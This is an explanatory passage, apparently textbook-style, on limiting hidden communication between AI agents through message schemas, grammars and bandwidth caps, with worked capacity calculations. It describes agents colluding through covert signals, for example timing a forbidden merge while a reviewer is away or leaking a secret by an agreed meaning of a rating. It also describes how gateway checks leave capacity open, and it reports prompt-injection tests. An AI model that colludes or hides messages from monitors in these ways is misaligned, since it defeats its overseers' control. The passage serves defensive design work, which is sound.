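# Restricting messages between AI agents to limit hidden communication: schemas, grammars and bandwidth limits

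## Hidden channels between AI agents, and three ways to narrow them

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan and carry out multi-step work, acting through software tools or by writing to other agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines the term similarly. Developers now link several agents that exchange messages as they work. For example, one agent plans a piece of work, another writes the code, and another runs the tests. A designer who wants some control over these messages sends them all through a gateway, a trusted component that can check, rewrite, delay or reject each message before it arrives.

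A hidden channel is any way for one agent to pass information to another that the system's designers did not intend. Security researchers use the older name "covert channel". Even a message that looks ordinary can carry hidden information. Agents could use such a channel to collude, which means working together towards a goal their overseers would not allow. One group of defences leaves the agents unchanged and restricts their messages through fixed formats, rules on which strings a model may produce, and caps on how much it may send.

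Reading every message at the gateway catches an agent that writes something openly wrong, but it is much less effective against information hidden in the agent's choices. An agent usually has many acceptable ways to report the same thing, and its choice among them can depend on something the reader at the gateway doesn't know. A receiver that can interpret the choice learns that information, while the reader sees an ordinary, accurate report. Agents also make choices beyond wording. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) treats each message as an envelope with five parts: the text, the data attached to it, any tool call, the timing, and any action on the surrounding system. Encrypting the envelope in transit keeps outsiders from reading it but doesn't restrict what the sender puts inside.

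Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) produced hidden signalling between language models in experiments reported in *Hidden in Plain Text*. Some of this signalling was an unintended result of badly specified training rewards.

### Lampson's bill

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, introduced the problem to computer security long before language models, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He described a customer who wants to run someone else's program and must give it confidential data for it to be useful. Ordinary access controls can keep the program from reading the customer's other files, but not from passing on the data it already has. Lampson noted that a program that computes the wrong answer at least leaves evidence, whereas the customer generally sees no sign of a leak.

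Lampson listed the routes by which a program might leak a customer's data to the program's owner, including files, messages to other programs, the load the program puts on the machine, and the bill. The owner needs a copy of the bill to get paid, and the program can make the amount depend on the customer's data. If the bill can be any sum from 0.00 to 9,999.99, there are a million possible amounts, each of which would pass as a bill. That is enough for the program to send the owner the answers to about twenty yes-or-no questions about the customer.

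Lampson's remedies still organise the field. He wrote that restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating the leak requires the more drastic step of giving the program no choice over the bill. The owner publishes a price list, and the customer, or an intermediary whom both sides trust, works out the bill from it. Lampson compared this to the purchase orders that industrial firms use. For a route such as machine load, the operating system would have to force the program's behaviour into a pattern fixed in advance, perhaps by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity, which can be inefficient. If the customer can tolerate some leakage, a more efficient alternative is to limit how much the route can carry. Schemas, grammars and bandwidth limits mostly take this approach.

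Lampson reserved the word "covert" for routes that nobody meant to carry information, such as machine load, and classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. Messages between agents are also legitimate in his sense. The agents cannot work together without them, so the designer has to find out how much other information they can carry.

The purchase-order solution is harder to reach with agents. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells the story with a customer who can't compute the bill or check it exactly, and can only see that it looks plausible. The only remaining guarantee is that the owner learns at most the amount of information one bill can carry, multiplied by the number of bills. This limit on information does not limit harm, since even a small capacity may be enough to do a great deal of damage.

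### The prisoners and the warden

Ten years after Lampson, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a second situation that researchers on colluding agents still cite. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through couriers who work for the warden. The warden lets them write on condition that he can read everything, and he hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered note. The prisoners accept because they need to plan an escape, but they insist on being able to tell a genuine note from a forgery. They also look for a way to communicate secretly through the notes the warden reads, which Simmons called a subliminal channel.

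The gateway is in the warden's position. It sees every message and may change any of them, but a message can still pass inspection because its visible content is innocent. Changing messages does help. American postal censors rephrased telegrams in the Second World War, and one of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". A reply came back asking whether father was dead or deceased. The censor had kept the meaning but removed a choice of words that evidently carried hidden information.

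Lampson's customer fears that her data will leak, and the warden fears an escape. In both cases, a message with a legitimate purpose can also vary in ways that purpose doesn't require, and those variations can be counted.

### Counting what a message can carry

The mathematician Claude Shannon presented these measures in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. He put meaning aside and argued that, for an engineer, the significant fact about a message is that the sender selected it from a set of possible messages. A harmless message can therefore carry a secret, because the sender's choice of that message can convey information regardless of what the message means.

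Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among M equally likely values carries log₂ M bits, so a choice among 8 carries 3, because it takes three such questions to identify one of 8 values. The bits from independent choices add up, so a message with one field of 8 values and another of 4 allows 32 combinations and carries 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

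Real choices are rarely even. Entropy is the average information in a choice once the odds are taken into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In Shannon's example, a source sends four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. Similarly, honest agents may report "no problems" nine times out of ten, which makes the entropy of their traffic low, but a dishonest agent can use the rare values more often. An audit that measures only honest traffic will therefore underestimate how much information the message format can carry.

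Mutual information measures how much a received message reveals about the one sent. It equals the receiver's uncertainty before the message arrives minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and flips one in a hundred. Because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, the line conveys 919 bits of information a second, 81 fewer than it would without errors. If the line flips half the digits, it conveys no information, even though half of them still arrive correct by chance. Leakage is the same kind of quantity, with the secret in place of the digits sent. Tailor writes it as I(S; T | A), the information that the transcript of admitted messages T gives about a hidden state S beyond what the permitted task information A already accounts for.

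Capacity is the largest mutual information that any sender could achieve over the channel. Noise lowers capacity, but Shannon proved that suitable coding can still send information at any rate below it with as few errors as one likes. A gateway that scrambles messages a little therefore reduces the flow of information but does not stop it.

Rules about form also lower capacity. Shannon showed how to calculate the effect by counting the signals that the rules allow and taking the logarithm. There are 16 possible strings of four binary digits, so one string carries up to 4 bits. If the rules forbid two 1s in a row, only 8 strings remain, and the limit falls to 3 bits. Shannon applied the method to telegraphy, where no space may follow another because two short spaces in a row would look the same as one long one. With this rule, the capacity is 0.539 bits per unit of time.

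Security engineers have measured hidden channels by their capacity for decades. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies this principle to language-model agents, with a monitor on everything an agent sends out. It argues that any claim about a covert channel is a claim about capacity and needs a number.

### One report, written three ways

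An agent that runs software tests might send this free-text report to an agent that plans the work: "Two of the forty tests failed, both in the payments module. I would rerun them before merging."

That is 94 characters. If the gateway checks only the length and allows any sequence of letters and spaces, each character can carry about 4.8 bits and the whole message about 450. Ordinary English carries far less because much of it is predictable. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) put the figure at roughly 1 bit per letter in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. Shannon had reached that estimate by asking people to guess the next letter of a text, and Zhong and colleagues got a consistent value by running a language model over 925 short stories. At that rate, the message could still carry about 94 bits through a gateway that reliably rejected everything except natural English.

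The 1-bit figure is an average that depends on what the reader has already seen. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that English keeps getting more predictable as the preceding text grows, out to about 10,000 characters. A short message without context is less predictable than the average suggests, so 94 bits is probably too low. The 94 bits also include the message's honest content. Hidden communication can use only the choices that remain once the facts are settled, and nobody can list those choices for free text.

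The second version has fixed fields:

- outcome: failed (one of 4 values)
- module: payments (one of 8)
- failures: 2 (a number from 0 to 15)
- next step: rerun (one of 4)

This is a schema, a fixed list of the fields a message may contain and the values each field may take. A message can now carry a maximum of exactly 2 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 11 bits, or slightly less if the gateway rejects contradictions such as a passed run with five failures. The planner no longer receives the total number of tests, which was forty.

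A schema fixes what the message contains but may leave open how the agent writes it. If the four fields can come in any order, there are 24 orders, and the choice of order can carry another 4.6 bits. A grammar constraint, a set of rules defining which strings a model may produce, can remove this channel. Software usually enforces the rules token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the model writes. A strict enough grammar permits only one way of writing each content, called its canonical form. Tailor's verifier similarly puts fields into a standard order and rejects unapproved synonyms at the gateway. The agent can still send hidden information through its choice of content. The gateway may be able to check the first three fields against the test log, but "rerun" and "ask a person" could both be reasonable next steps, which leaves the agent free to choose between them.

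In the third version, the agent chooses from a list of eight prepared reports, such as "all passed, merge" or "failures in one module, rerun", so its choice conveys at most 3 bits. The planner has to find out elsewhere which module failed.

A bandwidth limit caps the size, rate or total number of messages, or the bits they may carry. Suppose the gateway passes one report an hour, at a moment that the agent cannot influence:

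| Form of the report | Most one report can carry | Most a day of 24 reports can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, any 94 letters and spaces | about 450 bits | about 10,800 bits |
| Four fixed fields in a fixed order | 11 bits | 264 bits |
| One of eight prepared reports | 3 bits | 72 bits |

The total hidden capacity is the cap multiplied by whatever the format allows, so the cap helps most where the format is already tight. The totals would be higher if the agent could choose when to send, or whether to send at all.

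### Leaks, coordination and injected instructions

Whether 264 bits a day is a lot depends on what the designer wants to prevent. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) identify two security problems for interacting agents, unintended information sharing and undesirable coordination. Lampson's bill is an example of unintended sharing, and the prisoners' escape is an example of undesirable coordination.

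Injected instructions, by contrast, are text that the sender puts into a message and the receiving model follows as a command. The receiver is a victim and need not share any understanding with the sender, and the instruction may be plainly visible. Chu describes how one compromised agent in a company's system can spread malicious intent because the other agents trust their peers.

A restriction can stop one of these and barely affect the others. The four-field report blocks injected instructions, provided that no field accepts free text, as a "comments" field would. The same report can still leak 11 bits. An hourly cap on free text limits leaks much better than it limits injected instructions. At 10,800 bits a day, leaking a one-megabyte file would take about two years, but a command to delete the backups fits in a single message. Coordination can be the hardest of the three to prevent because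 it may need so little information. Two agents that have agreed on everything except when to act need only one yes-or-no signal, which they can send even when limited to the list of eight prepared reports.

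## Deciding what the restriction must prevent

The first step in restricting messages is to write down which agent might send a hidden signal, which agent might receive it, what secret they might pass or forbidden action they might coordinate, how many messages they will exchange, and what harm follows if the signal gets through.

Suppose the test agent in the example above can see the company's security findings, and the planner can write to an outside supplier. The secret might be whether the payments module has an unpatched flaw. The forbidden joint action might be merging a change while the human reviewer, who would refuse it, is away. The description should include the planner's access to the supplier because a receiver that can neither pass on a secret nor act on it can do little harm.

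### One day or 27 years

A bandwidth limit that protects against one danger can be useless against another. Suppose a gateway limits a hidden channel to one bit a day. Leaking a confidential record of 10,000 bits would then take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, but leaking one yes-or-no fact from that record would take a day.

Choosing between two prearranged joint plans also takes a day, even if either plan would take 10,000 bits to write out. Choosing among 1,024 such plans takes ten days.

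| What the sender must get across | At 1 bit a day | With one of eight prepared reports an hour (72 bits a day) |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no fact | 1 day | one report |
| A choice between two prearranged plans | 1 day | one report |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 days | just under 2 days |
| A 10,000-bit record | about 27 years | about 139 days |

The 128-bit key is an intermediate case. At one bit a day, a company that changes its keys every month loses at most 30 bits of each key, which leaves a thief at least 98 bits to guess. At 72 bits a day, the whole key could leak within two days, well before the monthly change.

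### Why a small leak can do great harm

In his June 2026 note, Schroeder de Witt builds a general argument on this mismatch. He distinguishes an information-theoretic guarantee, which limits how many bits the receiver can recover, from a harm-theoretic guarantee, which limits the worst damage to the customer. Designers often assume that a limit on bits also limits damage.

It is safe to assume that an ordinary program does not select the information it leaks. If a billing program leaks a few bits of a customer's file, it does not pick her credit score over a random fragment of the record. A strategic agent can choose which information to send according to its effect, so it has a reason to send the credit score.

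The argument is that confidential data often contains a short, damaging fact, such as a diagnosis or whether someone is likely to default on a loan. The sender and receiver both know enough about the world to recognise that fact as the one that matters, so they can agree on what to leak without using the channel. Two people who can't talk may similarly choose the same meeting place because it stands out. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point, or Schelling point. The channel has to carry only the answer, which may be a single bit. Cutting its capacity from 1,000 bits to 10 slows the leak of a whole file but makes no difference to agents leaking one bit.

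One could object that this is only compression, since shared knowledge acts as a codebook and the classical limits already allow for any code the sender might use. Schroeder de Witt grants this and doesn't dispute the limits on bits. He is concerned that a strategic sender chooses what to keep when it compresses, and keeps whatever does the most damage. He concludes that "removal, not reduction" is the remedy against such a sender.

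He also expects more capable monitors to help mainly with reading messages, probing agents and reducing capacity, while more capable agents get better at using the remaining capacity to coordinate. The note contains no experiment that tests whether the improvement in monitors would offset the improvement in agents.

### When low leakage does mean low harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions. A designer who can establish any one of them may infer low harm from low leakage:

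- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge and conventions they would need to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary capacity limits often satisfy the condition on entropy when harm is spread over many bits. If a stolen design is worthless until the thief has most of a 10,000-bit file, a channel limited to one bit a day leaks less than 4% of the file in a year. The classical reasoning holds in such cases even if the agents are strategic.

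For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, the gateway would have to keep the total over the whole period below one bit. Rare facts are even harder to protect because the answer has less entropy, only about 0.011 bits if one customer in a thousand has a certain diagnosis.

Keeping the capacity below the entropy isn't enough either. Suppose the gateway allows a single yes-or-no signal and adds noise that flips it 11% of the time. The capacity is then half a bit, below the one bit of entropy, but the receiver still gets the answer right 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt requires the channel to carry "almost no information" about the fact, and that stricter requirement is the one to use.

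Showing that a language-model agent is not strategic is difficult because developers train the agent instead of specifying its behaviour line by line, so nobody has a complete description to certify it against. An agent can also become strategic if an outsider takes control of it. If the outsider writes instructions for both agents, those instructions can also supply the shared convention, in which case two of the three conditions fail together.

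Researchers have tested the assumption about shared conventions only indirectly. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models games in which players who cannot communicate win by choosing the same answer. The games included 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The score was the probability that two randomly chosen players agree, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1.

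When asked to coordinate, the main group of seven models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where cultural cues mattered more. Models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long rationale and then used an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a shuffled list.

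The results give limited support for mixing model families to break shared conventions, since a short instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans brought the mixed models up to human level or beyond. However, every player in these games saw the same short list of answers. Colluding agents would have to settle on a damaging fact in a record that only one of them has read, and also on which report stands for "yes", which is a harder task that the games did not test. Schroeder de Witt himself cites preliminary work in which reliable coordination seems to depend on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. The assumption that agents can coordinate this way is plausible enough for a designer to plan around, but the evidence doesn't show that any two agents can do it on first meeting.

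### Weighing a leak by its value to the receiver

Leaks of equal size can do unequal harm. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) gives the example that revealing your mother's maiden name is risky because banks use it to identify customers by telephone, while revealing your grandmother's is harmless. The paper proposes ranking designs of a system by how much power each gives an attacker to defeat the system's goal.

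Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a system's visible behaviour reveals about its secrets, provides a way to calculate the value of a leak. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced the gain function g(w, x), which gives the benefit to the receiver of making guess w when the secret is x. The guess can concern the whole secret, part of it, or some property of it. Before any message arrives, the receiver's best expected gain is

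V = max over w of Σₓ p(x) g(w, x)

After a message arrives, the receiver can choose the best guess given that message. V′ is the resulting gain, averaged over all possible messages. The leakage is the increase from V to V′, measured as either a ratio or a difference.

The choice can greatly change how serious a leak appears. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes a database of 1,000 random 10-bit passwords, 10,000 bits in all, and a program that reveals one password picked at random. If the receiver gains only by guessing the entire database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. If the receiver gains by guessing any one user's password, it rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so both leaks are 10 bits when measured by ratio. The increase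 in probability, however, is negligible for the whole database and about 0.999 for the single password.

A message chosen from M possibilities can multiply the receiver's expected gain by at most M, whatever the secret is and however the sender encodes it. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) defines a related measure, maximal leakage, for a designer who doesn't know which function of the secret the adversary wants. If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, the message multiplies the adversary's chance of guessing the function's value by at most 2^ℓ, even if the adversary picks the function after seeing the message.

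These results answer part of Schroeder de Witt's criticism of quantitative information flow. He objects that its models fix in advance what the adversary values, whereas strategic agents can choose what to value. A limit that holds for every function applies whatever they choose, but the designer must still work out how much harm each choice could do.

The limit on the ratio also assumes that the receiver never loses anything by guessing, and collusion can easily break that assumption. Suppose that merging the forbidden change gains the agents 10 units if the reviewer is away and loses them 100 if the reviewer is present, and that the reviewer is away one day in ten. Without a signal, the planner does nothing, because acting would lose the agents 89 units on average, and so they gain nothing. If the test agent uses one bit a day to signal whether the reviewer is away, the planner acts only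 on safe days, and the agents gain 1 unit a day on average. Because their gain without the signal is zero, no finite ratio can express the increase.

The difference works in this case, and a designer can state it in money. The stakes are €1 million if no guess earns the receiver over €1 million more for one value of the secret than for another. The 2014 analysis by Alvim and colleagues then implies that learning a secret with N possible values gains the receiver at most €1 million × (1 − 1/N) on average. This limit is €500,000 for one yes-or-no fact and almost €1 million for a 10,000-bit record, so at equal stakes a single bit can be worth about half as much as the entire record.

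The same analysis offers some protection for secrets the designer forgot to list. In an example it borrows from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from statistics that never mention him. Alvim and colleagues prove that the leak about such a correlated secret cannot exceed the channel's capacity, whatever the correlation is.

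### Short messages and long averages

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) point out in *Covert Channels* that capacity per unit of time has another weakness as a measure of safety, because it describes what a channel can do over the long run. They give the example of a channel that carries one bit per use, where the first use takes one tick of a clock and each later use takes twice as long as the one before. After n uses, the channel has carried n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so its average rate falls towards zero and its capacity is zero. Yet it delivers 4 bits without error in the first 15 ticks. A channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that also has zero capacity.

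Moskowitz and Kang's small-message criterion uses three numbers: the length of a short message in bits, the time it takes to arrive, and the fidelity with which it arrives. They wanted designers to use the criterion alongside capacity, which remains the right measure for long files. The designer decides what combination of the three to tolerate and sets a stricter limit for more sensitive secrets. For agents, the criterion rules out limits that are only averages, because a limit of one bit a day, averaged over a year, would let an agent send 365 bits on the first of January.

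Fidelity needs a baseline, because a receiver can often guess well without any message. Decoder advantage is how much more often a decoder guesses the secret correctly by reading the messages than by always guessing the most likely value. It can be misleading for rare secrets. Alvim and colleagues use the example of a cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 7% of healthy people. If one person in 125 has cancer, a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%. "No cancer" is still the best guess, so the decoder advantage is zero. With equal numbers of people with and without cancer, a decoder that trusts the test is right 91.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A specification for a rare secret should therefore require balanced test cases.

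### A specification that a reviewer can check

For the test agent and the planner, the specification might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | The test agent, which can see security findings, and the planner, which can write to a supplier |
| Secret | Whether the payments module has an unpatched flaw |
| Forbidden joint action | Merging a change that the reviewer has not approved |
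| Period and messages | Any 30 days, the longest the company takes to patch a flaw; 720 reports, one an hour |
| Tolerated leakage | With all 720 reports and equal numbers of flawed and sound modules, a decoder is right at most 52% of the time |
| Worst outcome | Thieves use the flaw before the patch and take up to €200,000, the most that the payment system will release without a human check |

A reviewer can test a proposed format against these entries. A list of eight prepared reports allows up to 3 × 720 = 2,160 bits in the period, and revealing the secret takes only one, so the list alone cannot justify the 52% figure. The company could keep security findings away from the test agent or prevent it from choosing which report to send. It could also accept that the secret may get out and rely on the €200,000 ceiling. To prevent the forbidden merge, it could have the code repository reject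 any change without the reviewer's signature, which works however many bits the agents exchange.

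## Designing the message schema and counting what it can carry

Once the specification sets a limit on leakage, the designer can choose a message format and check whether it stays within that limit by adding up the bits its independent fields can carry.

### What each type of field can carry

A yes-or-no (Boolean) field carries at most 1 bit. A field with k listed values carries up to log₂ k bits, and a whole number from a to b carries up to log₂(b − a + 1) bits.

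The schema has to fix a decimal number's precision as well as its range, because there are infinitely many decimals between 0 and 1. A price from 0.00 to 999.99 has 100,000 possible values and carries up to 16.6 bits. If the schema specifies only "a number", a program that uses the common 64-bit format leaves room for almost 64 bits. JSON, the text format agents commonly use to exchange structured data, sets no limit on the number of digits.

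The gateway can solve this by rounding. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* rounds the average brightness of images, which no filter can remove without making the image useless. Rounding to 8 levels leaves 3 bits per image, and rounding to 2 leaves 1.

A date within a known year carries up to 8.5 bits. Adding the time to the nearest second raises this to almost 25, so the schema should include a time only if the receiver needs one.

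How much an identifier such as an order number can carry depends on what the gateway checks. If the gateway looks the number up among 5,000 open orders, the field carries at most 12.3 bits. If it checks only the format, a random UUID, a common type of identifier, can carry 122 bits, almost enough for the 128-bit encryption key in the earlier example.

Free text can carry by far the most information. The alphabet that Scheibner and colleagues used for English from the internet has 93 characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation. A sender who can choose freely among them can encode about 6.5 bits per character. If the schema accepts any of the over one million possible Unicode characters, the sender can encode about 20 bits per character.

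| Field | Example | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | In stock: yes or no | 1 bit |
| Fixed list | One of 8 suppliers | 3 bits |
| Bounded integer | Rating from 0 to 10 | 3.5 bits |
| Decimal, fixed precision | Price from 0.00 to 999.99 | 16.6 bits |
| Decimal, 64-bit format | Any number | almost 64 bits |
| Date | Any day in one year | 8.5 bits |
| Date and time | Any second in one year | 24.9 bits |
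| Identifier, checked against a list | One of 5,000 open orders | 12.3 bits |
| Identifier, format check only | Any random UUID | 122 bits |
| Free text | 300 characters from an alphabet of 93 | about 1,960 bits |

### A report with 5,280 possible messages

Suppose one agent reads suppliers' offers and reports on them to a second agent, which places the orders. Each report has four fields:

- supplier: one of 8
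- rating: 0 to 10
- in stock: yes or no
- delivery time: 1 to 30 days

There are 8 × 11 × 2 × 30 = 5,280 possible reports, and log₂ 5,280 is about 12.4 bits. Adding the bits for each field gives the same total (3 + 3.46 + 1 + 4.91).

Like the 11 bits for the test agent's report, this figure is an upper limit that includes the honest content and assumes a fixed field order and spelling.

Forbidding odd combinations of values barely reduces how much a report can carry. If the gateway rejects any report of a supplier that is rated 0 and in stock, 240 possible reports disappear, and a choice among the remaining 5,040 still carries 12.3 bits. Even forbidding half of all reports removes only one bit. Making the values coarser reduces capacity more. The ordering agent may only need a rating of poor, fair or good, and a delivery time of up to one week, up to two, or longer. That leaves 8 × 3 × 2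 × 3 = 144 possible reports, or 7.2 bits.

A free-text report of 300 characters would carry about 300 bits, or 24 times as much as the four fields, based on Zhong and colleagues' estimate of 1 bit per letter. They measured 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, or roughly 280 to 370 bits for the report.

*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists a wider range of estimates, from Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter to 1.77, a figure based on a million characters by a single author. At these rates, the free-text report would carry between 180 and 530 bits, still at least 14 times as much as the structured one.

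These figures hold only if the gateway rejects anything that isn't ordinary English. For a security review, the safer figure is the 1,960 bits in the table, or about 6,000 if the field accepts any Unicode character.

### Optional fields, lists and comments

Making a field optional gives it one extra value, "absent". If all four fields of the supplier report are optional, there are 9 × 12 × 3 × 31 = 10,044 possible reports, or 13.3 bits, which is less than one bit more than when all four are required. JSON also distinguishes a missing field from one that is present but set to "null". If every field can be either missing or null, the total rises to 14.0 bits.

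Unlisted fields are a much bigger problem. JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON messages, accepts extra fields unless the designer sets "additionalProperties" to false. A sender can give these fields any name and any content, so a schema without that setting doesn't limit how much information a message can carry, however tightly it restricts the listed fields.

A message that can list up to five supplier reports can carry 61.8 bits, five times as much as a single report. Requiring at most one report per supplier, with the suppliers in a fixed order, cuts this to 52.6 bits. Even if every item had to be identical, a list of 0 to 1,000 items could carry about 10 bits through its length alone, and a list with no maximum length could carry an unlimited number of bits.

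A single comment field can defeat an otherwise tight schema. Adding an optional 300-character comment to the supplier report raises the total from 12.4 bits to over 300, even if every comment is ordinary English. The four original fields then account for only 4% of the total, so tightening them further would barely reduce it while the comment field remains.

### The limit for a gateway with a fixed list

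The count of 3 bits for eight prepared reports applies when the agent sends exactly one report an hour. If the agent can stay silent or have a message rejected, the receiver may also observe that nothing arrived, which makes nine possible outcomes instead of eight.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let S be the secret and Z what comes out of the gateway, which is either one of D listed messages or nothing. Then

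I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂(D + 1)

The equality is the definition of mutual information, where H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that someone who knows the secret still has about the output. This uncertainty can't be negative, so leaving it out can't lower the total. The last step holds because entropy is greatest when all D + 1 outcomes are equally likely.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the agent produced its message, so the limit holds for a strategic agent as well as a careless one. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) derives the limit for a gateway between a model and its tools, using the data-processing inequality. This theorem implies that a gateway whose only access to the secret is through the messages it receives can't add information about it.

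For eight prepared reports, the limit is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Over the 720 hours in the earlier specification, this is about 2,280 bits instead of 2,160. The extra outcome adds less than a thousandth of a bit for the supplier report and matters most for very short lists. A gateway that permits only one message, such as "stop", still lets the agent send 1 bit because it can choose whether to send the message.

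The limit assumes that the receiver can't tell one rejection from another. If the gateway tells the receiver which of five reasons caused a rejection, there are D + 6 outcomes: the D messages, the five kinds of rejection, and silence. The limit also doesn't account for when a message arrives.

D has to be the number of possible complete messages, and Metere's own application undercounts them. It sets D to the number of capabilities that a tool package has declared, such as reading files or contacting the network. With ten capabilities, the formula gives 3.5 bits per request. But a request also includes arguments, such as the address to contact, and the gateway's rule checks only whether the capability is on the list. A freely chosen address can carry far more than 3.5 bits. Metere does acknowledge another gap, that a model can disclose information in a plain message to the user without invoking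 any capability.

### Schemas built to stop injected instructions

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues tested schemas of this kind in working agents, as a defense against injected instructions rather than hidden signals (*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, 2025).

Their design divides the work between two agents. A quarantined agent reads untrusted material, such as customer reviews or incoming email, but takes no actions. A privileged agent takes the actions but never sees the untrusted text. Earlier designs of this type let nothing readable pass from the quarantined agent to the privileged one, which ruled out any task where the right action depends on the untrusted text. Jacob and colleagues allow four types of value to pass:

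- integers
- decimal numbers
- Booleans
- choices from a list of phrases that the designer has vetted

The designer can combine these values into larger messages and lists. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short to guard against attacks that decode a long series of permitted values. They enforce the schema with the structured-output feature that most model providers offer.

They built an ordinary and a protected version of three agents. The first uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to shop in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the researchers generated some and added an injected instruction to one review of the product the agent was supposed to buy. In the protected version, the quarantined agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The shopping agent works with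 the median scores and the number of reviews.

The second agent, which also runs on GPT-4o, arranges meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. A malicious correspondent replies by telling the agent to send the user's calendar. The protected version of the agent receives only a list of proposed time slots.

The third agent fixes software. The researchers tested it with the newer GPT-5.2 model on 180 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of coding tasks. They injected an instruction to create an unrelated file. In the protected version, the quarantined agent chooses one of 52 bug categories and one of three repair sizes, then lists suspicious regions of code, giving each a file number, line numbers and one of eight roles.

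A planning agent that has seen only this handoff and the code writes three repair plans in plain English. A judge that has read the original report picks one and can return only its number. The privileged agent therefore gets a detailed plan, but the judge's choice adds at most 1.6 bits of information from the untrusted report.

| Agent | Task success, ordinary | Task success, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
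|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are expected from the design, since the injected text never reaches the agent that acts. The researchers used one fixed attack text per agent, so the results check that the software works as intended but don't measure how well it resists attackers who adapt. Task success rose by only three shopping requests out of 500 and one meeting out of 100, so it is safer to treat these gains as no change.

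The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues think this is because natural language is important in real bug reports. They also needed a lot of testing on a separate set of bugs to find a workable schema.

### Why the same schemas leave room for signals

An agent can't inject an instruction by sending the number 7, because 7 isn't a command. But if two cooperating agents share a convention that a rating of 7 means the payments module has a flaw, sending a 7 conveys that secret as well as a sentence would.

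Jacob and colleagues did not set out to stop hidden signals, and their integer type covers all whole numbers and their decimal type all real numbers. That may be acceptable for injected instructions, since a longer number is still not a command, but a number of unlimited length can carry hidden signals just as free text can. A 1,000-digit number can carry about 3,300 bits, more than the 300-character comment field with its 93-character alphabet. The cap on list length has little effect if a single number in the list can be that long.

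Some of their schemas do set ranges. Two scores from 0 to 10 allow 121 combinations, or 6.9 bits per review. If the model receives only the median of each score, the two medians carry at most 8.8 bits in total, however many reviews there are.

The bug report can carry much more information, even with every number bounded. In a repository with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a handoff that lists five code regions can carry about 172 bits. Such a message can't contain an injected instruction, but it can hold a 128-bit encryption key.

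The restriction also applies in only one direction. Jacob and colleagues let the privileged agent send anything to the quarantined agent, on the grounds that the quarantined agent can't act on it. To guard against collusion, the designer needs a schema for both directions, especially where the privileged agent holds the secrets, as the scheduling agent holds the user's calendar.

They also note that a hostile review can still cause the quarantined agent to report a false score. The score would be valid under the schema, and the shopping agent would have no way to detect the error.

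### Passing on content without reading it

Some content, such as an email address or the description of a meeting, has no short list of possible values. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to handle such content, the "dual LLM" pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

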